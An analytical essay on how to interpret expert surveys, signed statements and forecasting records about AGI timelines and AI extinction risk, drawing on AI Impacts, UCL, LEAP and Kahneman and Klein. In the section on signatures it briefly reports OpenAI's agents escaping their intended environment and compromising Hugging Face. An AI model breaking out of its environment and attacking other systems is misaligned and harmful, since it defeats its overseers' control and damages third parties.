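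Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists, and the year in which they expected this agreement if it happened. They did not forecast when the system itself would exist. The experts' medians were 80% and 2050, and the superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

Asking in this way is useful because someone can later settle the question by polling the panel. But panellists might take years to agree that a system meets the definition, or might agree too early, so their forecast of the panel's agreement could differ from their view of when AGI will arrive. The year is also conditional, so someone who held exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of majority agreement by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), and would put it at 50% only for a date some years later. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median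 date for AGI itself, without mentioning the panel's agreement or the condition. A footnote from the institute also defines AGI differently, as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked about AGI without mentioning a date (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. A researcher who thinks AGI is likely but not inevitable could have disagreed, and one who expects it in 300 years could have agreed.

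| Survey | What AI must be able to do | What the experts forecast or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | When this will be feasible | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | When this will be feasible | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost | Whether and when most panellists will agree that it exists | Median 80% before 2100, and 2050 if it happens |
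| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Most tasks, at least as well as people, in Tech Brew's description of AGI | Whether AI research will inevitably lead to it | 51% agree, 24% disagree |

These rows are not four endorsements of the same forecast, even though a writer could summarize any of them as "experts expect human-level AI".

### Extinction or something like it

AI Impacts also asked its respondents about extinction, randomly assigning each person one of three versions of the question. It asked some for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and others for the probability that this will happen within 100 years. It asked the rest for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome.

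The median answer was 10% for the version of the question about loss of control and 5% for the other two. These cannot all be the considered opinion of one group, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Across AI Impacts' questions about extremely bad outcomes, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

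Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he objected to many of the questions as coming from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought people could use almost any answer to those questions to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

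Dietterich's point about the assumption is fair for questions that make that assumption. The three versions above do not, and a respondent who thought advanced AI impossible could have answered 0%. Van Erven's complaint applies to them more directly. If one respondent imagines terrorists using AI to design a virus and another imagines machines taking over governments, both may answer 5% while estimating the chances of different events.

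In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* but did not name Dietterich. Much of the reply concerns whether worried people were more likely to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. Grace also argues that even rough guesses are informative, because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers contradict that assumption.

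These are good replies to the charge that a few alarmed researchers produced the result, but they do not show what the respondents had in mind. Grace of AI Impacts concedes that it is not clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes. Headlines in early 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey supports the weaker claim that about half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction *or* a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power.

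The format of the answer may also matter. Grace discusses a 2023 experiment in which people saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to give the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those people gave as percentages. She answers that, to her knowledge, this result has been seen only once, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is plausible, but an effect this large is a reason to treat the 5% as a sign of real concern among researchers rather than a measurement of the risk.

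### A probability and a main worry

The UCL researchers asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", describes how the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into topics. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

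This result is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%, even though the two seem to conflict. If every AI researcher thought there was a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or similar disempowerment, and a 95% chance that it would flood elections with false information, the median answer to AI Impacts would be 5%. Yet there could easily be no mention of extinction in the answers to UCL, because people can take a risk seriously without naming it as their main worry.

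Even experts who are optimistic about AI can give the 5% estimate. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided the topics. Karanam notes that other researchers worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values, and the team counted these answers separately, at 4.0%. Another 2.0% mentioned the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% mentioned human disempowerment, which AI Impacts had included in its extinction question. Because an answer could fall under more than one topic, the four topics together cover at most about 10% of the answers, which is still a small minority but three times the figure in the article's summary.

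Other differences between the surveys could also matter. UCL's was a year later, and by AI Impacts' account only 4% of the people UCL invited responded. But the different questions are enough to produce the different results. UCL's answers are good evidence that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first, but poor evidence that researchers consider it improbable. Karanam says the value of the answers did not lie in predicting anything.

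### What a signature commits the signer to

Public statements seem to avoid some of these problems because everyone who signs has accepted the same text. Readers may still attribute claims to the signers that the text doesn't contain.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed to a judgement about priorities, and the statement contains no probability, date, policy or explanation of how extinction would happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%, since 1% would be an enormous risk for an outcome that bad. The signatures are evidence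 that these people thought the risk too large to ignore, but they don't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a longer statement, which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the count on its own page. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The text makes several claims:

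- Leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
- There is a real risk that AI capabilities will then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.
- Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".
- Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to set the pace for everyone.

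It ends with the single request that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

A signer has therefore asked for the means to slow down, which does not commit anyone to the view that AI companies should slow down now or will ever need to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, who gives a slightly higher count, accurately reports in the body of her article that the employees want tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". In her headline, they ask for help with an "AI slowdown plan", which a hurried reader could take for a plan to slow down.

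Some signers believe more than the statement contains. In comments published with it, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and writes that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination *may* be needed. Laura Weidinger of Google starts from the possibility that AI will be as transformational as electricity. Christian Ryan of Anthropic thinks the liberties of the free world depend on a US-supported effort.

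These reasons differ, but unlike those of the surveyors who disagreed about the ground, they could all be correct, so their variety does not weaken the case for the request. It also means that the other signatures cannot count as support for Gao's view, because Schulman could have signed the same text while thinking the race much less dangerous.

The same caution applies to later, stronger warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) appeared in September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, and after OpenAI had paused some of its work on frontier models. The article quotes an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Ball was writing for himself, and people who signed the July statement did not endorse his essay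 or OpenAI's pause by signing it.

A list of signatures also can't show that a consensus exists, because it leaves out everyone who read the text and declined to sign. To find out what share of AI company employees agree with the text, someone has to survey a defined group and count the people who disagree.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported the results of such a survey in November. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This goes further than the July request, which was only for the ability to slow down. But "slowing or stopping" combines people who want somewhat longer gaps between new models with people who want no new models at all. The result shows that a majority favours going slower than now, and it can be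 cited as majority support for a halt only if more than half chose stopping by itself.

Comparing this result with UCL's does not establish that researchers have become more cautious since 2024, although they may well have. In the UCL survey, Tech Brew reports, four in ten respondents said that AI should *not* be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured developing it that fast. UCL's 40% may include many researchers who were content with the pace of 2024 and did not want a slowdown, but still rejected "as quickly as possible". Measuring the change would require asking comparable groups of researchers the same question in both years.

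## Which questions expertise can answer, and the record on AI

Experts can all agree on a clear claim and still be unreliable about it. A person can be reliable on one kind of question and much less reliable on another that looks similar. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists ten years later. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how fast the software was improving, but the need for radiologists also depends on regulators, insurers and the parts of the job other than reading scans.

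### When experience makes people reliable

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reports that they came to agree about when to trust intuition.

Klein's examples include fire commanders, who usually think of only one plan and need no other, and nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman's scepticism goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they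 used only part of the information the clinicians had.

Two conditions explain the difference. The environment must be regular enough that things a person can observe predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse sees many babies and soon finds out whether each one had an infection, while a psychologist who predicts that a patient will become violent may never hear what happened. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the conditions are connected, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

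Confidence is a poor substitute for either condition. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared whole professions. Those that performed well included weather forecasters, astronomers, livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers performed badly. Experts tended to do better when they judged things rather than human behaviour, and when the same problem came up repeatedly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, as one would expect if competence depends on the task as well as the profession.

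Politics offers little of the regularity that Kahneman and Klein require. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did worse than simple statistical extrapolation, and specialists were hardly better in their own area than well-informed outsiders. Tetlock later helped identify superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, so skill at political forecasting is possible. But most of their questions resolved within about a year, which gave them feedback.

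A good theory can replace personal experience. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead because observations have confirmed the laws of motion many times. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, but they do have trends. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. Someone forecasting next year's test scores can therefore use a trend and will soon learn the result, but there are no earlier arrivals of AGI for forecasters to learn from.

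### What expertise lends to a claim

An AI researcher's expertise supports some of their statements about AI more than others. In one interview, a researcher might say that a model has passed a test, that AI will match people by 2035, that extinction would outweigh any benefit AI could bring, and that governments should halt the training of larger models.

The researcher who ran the test is well placed to know the result, and others can rerun it. The forecast uses the same technical knowledge but adds assumptions about money, politics and future discoveries. The statement about extinction is a value judgement, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. A moral philosopher may be able to show that someone's values conflict or have consequences the person would reject, but moral philosophers disagree on many moral questions.

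Policy advice depends on facts, forecasts and values. A researcher who recommends a halt has to predict what would happen with and without it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that a policymaker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how progress would differ under different investment or diplomatic strategies. Even then, a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts and want different policies, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

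When experts agree on a policy, a layperson should find out which parts of the case for it fall within the experts' field. If climate scientists unanimously favoured a carbon tax, their agreement would be strong evidence about warming and much weaker evidence about taxes.

### How a layperson can identify the experts

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a layperson who must choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the layperson could use:

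- the arguments the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including through degrees and prizes
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

A layperson cannot check the technical premises of an argument, but may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while a rival does not. Judging experts this way favours skilled debaters, who may be wrong. Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they did not all adopt the opinion from the same person. Prizes show what someone has achieved, which may have little to do with the question. Hinton's Nobel Prize, for example, is excellent evidence of his expertise in neural networks but little evidence of expertise in hospital staffing. People on every side of the AI debate have interests in it, since employees of AI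 companies may own shares in them and prominent critics have reputations to protect.

Track records are the most useful of the five where they exist. In Goldman's example, a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. A few correct predictions that were hard to guess would justify trusting the same astronomer about the next eclipse.

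The reasons for trusting an astronomer about astronomy don't justify trusting her about vitamins. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who judge questions outside their field. They often lack the relevant evidence or skills, and may not notice because they are used to being right. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for serious disease on evidence that medical researchers found weak. Ballantyne also notes that many questions belong to more than one field, so an expert in any one of them is partly an outsider.

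In CFR's survey of 350 foreign policy experts, respondents were split over how widely the most advanced AI will spread. Their disagreement seems to rest on how much data and computing power progress will require, a technical question on which an expert in diplomacy has no obvious advantage. More than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. Those questions are much closer to the respondents' field, though Tetlock's results are a reason for caution even there.

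### Who is an expert on advanced AI

The people who build AI models know the most about how they work, and some have seen their employers' unreleased models. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses, because they are familiar with the technology and its progress. They also warn that, as far as they know, the researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting. Some of the field's founders made badly wrong predictions. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

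Daily use of AI may not provide good feedback either. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced software developers worked with and without early-2025 AI tools. The developers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on how productive people in a laboratory or office feel.

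Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have a measured record of forecasting accuracy, and they are practised at asking how often similar things have happened before. Relying on past cases could be a handicap if advanced AI breaks with the past. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill at forecasting in one domain does not necessarily carry over to others. Sarma and colleagues conclude that nobody has an empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters.

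Economists have an obvious claim to expertise on jobs and growth, since they study how technologies spread and why the effects often take decades. Some of their findings also bear on how fast AI itself could improve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so that each advance takes ever more effort. But the data come from a period when people did the research, and may not apply if AI can do it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who is sceptical of the larger claims for AI, deliberately limited one analysis of its effects to ten years.

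Safety researchers study the possibility of losing control of advanced AI, a subject many other experts have never studied, so they are more likely to know the arguments and the experimental evidence. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose this work, so safety researchers' agreement that the danger is serious may partly reflect who joined the field. Excluding them would create the opposite bias, because people who think the danger is imaginary rarely spend years studying it.

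Fisher and Severini want historians and philosophers of technology to take a larger part in the dispute over whether AGI will transform society. They argue that the dispute rests more on assumptions about history than on technical knowledge, and that technical experts often do not notice these assumptions. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Someone who knows about this prediction may be slower to trust an exponential curve.

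However, knowing the past does not settle which curve to use. Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, prefers curves that level off, and one of them implied that internet use would stabilise at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92%. They also seem to go too far in treating the dispute as largely non-technical, because whether larger models will handle unfamiliar problems is partly a technical question. The answer could change when many people expect AGI to arrive.

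Agreement among model builders is most useful for predicting what AI will soon be able to do, and agreement among economists for predicting what employers will do with it. A forecast that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2035 depends on both, so a consensus in either group alone supports only part of the forecast.

### The record on AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

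Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily have arisen by chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Expertise and forecasting skill therefore both seem to have helped.

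Neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
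| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. This is evidence in the experts' favour, but it is much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together. Multiplying them treats the outcomes as independent, but rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so a group that misjudged that progress was likely to misjudge every outcome.

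Another possibility is that the experts expected more progress in whatever they studied. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect rapid change would produce forecasts that look good for AI but are too optimistic for hydrogen.

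Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules.

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Most were recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

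| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
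| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted two of the test scores almost exactly. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating public concern by a factor of about three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions. That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since test scores come out every few weeks and follow visible trends.

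LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, has made larger errors. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader commented on the post that the test set had only 15 problems. If so, the experts had expected AI to solve about two in 2026, and it solved five. The forecast was still badly wrong, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that progress ran five years ahead of expectations.

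A more consequential test came from mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert put the probability at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but AI gave substantial help on either account.

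Events with a probability of 10% happen one time in ten, so this outcome alone cannot prove that the median forecast was unreasonable. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Some of the low answers may reflect the prize rules rather than the mathematics. The rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and many respondents thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible.

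Other respondents argued that current AI could not produce the new concepts such problems demand, or that it would need an entirely new architecture. The solution is evidence against both arguments, though weaker evidence if OpenAI's agents started from Buckmaster's method. Respondents with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore the statement or dismiss it as a corporate pronouncement. Discounting a company's claims about its own prospects is usually sensible, and follows from Goldman's advice about interests. In this case, the low forecasts now look worse than the high ones, although OpenAI published the solution, not Google DeepMind.

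Recent errors about AI capabilities have mostly been underestimates, which is a reason to raise similar short-run forecasts. The record over a longer period is different. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed. Correcting for underestimates in 1965 would have made Simon's forecast even worse.

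### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of opinions about those risks, so a layperson can't use short-run accuracy to decide which opinion to adopt.

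In the AI Digest survey, too, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two people can predict the same test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. One may think a model that passes the tests is close to replacing researchers, while the other may think the tests leave out most of the job.

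Underestimating AI progress could still be a reason to distrust low estimates of extinction risk, and superforecasters gave lower forecasts than AI experts for both progress and risk. But faster progress directly affects only part of the risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50%, and the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives at 0.76%. The total is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the tournament. If progress made AGI certain, the total would only double to 0.76%, still well below the AI experts' median of 3%. To close the gap, the forecaster would also have to raise the chance that AGI causes extinction. Earlier arrival might justify that, by leaving less time to prepare, but test scores can't be used to work out how much to raise it.

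These findings rest on 38 questions, only some of them about AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute can then test whether accuracy over eight years predicts people's views on long-run risk better than accuracy over three. Until then, the record can help someone decide whom to trust about next year's models, but it is almost no help in deciding whom to trust about extinction.

### Whether extinction probabilities have any basis

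The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no record could help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably yield a very low figure, but that figure would describe current AI rather than the future technology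 that people fear.

A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid that nobody has seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency and damage. The future of AI depends on discoveries and government decisions, and no such theory exists for either.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections need not extend to something so different. They add that ordinary scoring cannot detect someone who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, except that one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with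 the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy.

The difficulty depends on that spread, because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so the exaggeration rarely matters. If researchers instead asked both forecasters about 1,000 unrelated events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the cautious forecaster would expect about ten to happen, and almost certainly none would. Researchers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks with questions like these. They still could not show that a forecaster without the habit was right about AI, so the argument from dissimilarity still holds.

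Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI may be more likely to become forecasters or safety researchers, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an uncertain forecaster does best to report the higher end of the plausible range. That inference seems only partly right. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero should say 1%. In ratio terms, 1% is closer to the high figure than to the low one, but it is also the correct probability given that uncertainty.

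Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader of the essay asked why, if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should not also want policies that would help if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify doing so. That is a principle about who has the burden of proof in politics, and people can accept it without thinking the risk is small.

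Refusing to give a number does not avoid the problem either. A government that does nothing about a danger treats it as small enough to ignore, and words such as "negligible" may mean different things to different readers, as "a serious possibility" did to Sherman Kent's colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because a record of predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones. Their argument is strongest against treating an average of extinction estimates as a measurement. It does not show that the estimates are too high, and a policymaker who ignored them would still have to decide how much to spend on prevention.

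### Expressing uncertainty without a probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, offers another response to the same difficulty. It proposes that experts report separately how much evidence they have for a catastrophe, how much they have against it, and how much they do not know.

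In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of sides the person has not seen.

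Write C for the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for the certainty that it will not, and I for ignorance, so that the three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as:

p = C / (C + N)

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could then mean very different things. With C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, the expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. With C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, the expert has almost no evidence either way, and the Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker could tell these apart by also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't.

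The questions would probably improve many surveys, because they separate experts who have studied a risk and think it moderate from experts who are guessing. Combining the answers is harder. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule for combining the answers gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

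The 4.2% also depends on a starting probability of 50%, which makes an expert's estimate of 15% evidence *against* catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1%, and separate evidence had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe. Combining that evidence with Bayes' rule would give a probability of about 81%. A layperson who hears only "15%" and "20%" cannot tell which calculation is appropriate without asking the experts where they started and what changed their minds.

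Lohn concedes that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. Lohn also suggests that high Plausibility figures could motivate more aggressive policy. But someone who knows nothing about a claim, whether it concerns AI or an alien landing, must give it a Plausibility of 1. A high figure may therefore be a better reason to fund research than to restrict a technology.

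## Independence: shared evidence, shared training and deference

Multiplying experts' likelihood ratios and Lohn's way of combining Belief and Plausibility both work only if the experts are independent. But experts read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and listen to one another. When ten experts who are each right 60% of the time agree, they provide evidence of about 58 to 1 if they are independent, but only 1.5 to 1 if nine of them copied the tenth.

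Independence, under which one expert's opinion does not help predict another's once the truth is known, amounts to two conditions. With T for the claim and E1 and E2 for two experts' endorsements of it, they are:

P(E2 | E1, T) = P(E2 | T)

P(E2 | E1, not-T) = P(E2 | not-T)

Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence* that checking one of the two conditions is usually enough. But two doctors could meet the first condition and not the second if they recognise a disease by different signs but both mistake the same harmless ailment for it.

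Independent experts will often agree if they are good at finding the truth. Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five in six yes-or-no questions correctly. If they are independent, they give the same answer 72% of the time, nearly always because both are right. Frequent agreement is therefore not evidence of dependence. Detecting dependence would require checking whether Chad does unusually badly on the questions that Beth gets wrong.

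### Copying, shared data and shared training

Dependence is easiest to see when one expert copies another. Goldman compares this to a rumour, which is no more credible after four people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source. Alexandra (2014) says that someone who believes the rumour more each time they hear it makes the mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

Experts who never communicate can still rely on the same data. If fifty researchers analyse measurements from one badly calibrated instrument, they may all reach the same false conclusion, even if each works alone.

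Shared training and assumptions can have the same effect even when the data differ. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge the sex of chickens from their strut, and one woman judges it from their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the woman calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. The millions may have discovered their method separately, but if it is wrong about this chicken, they all make the same mistake.

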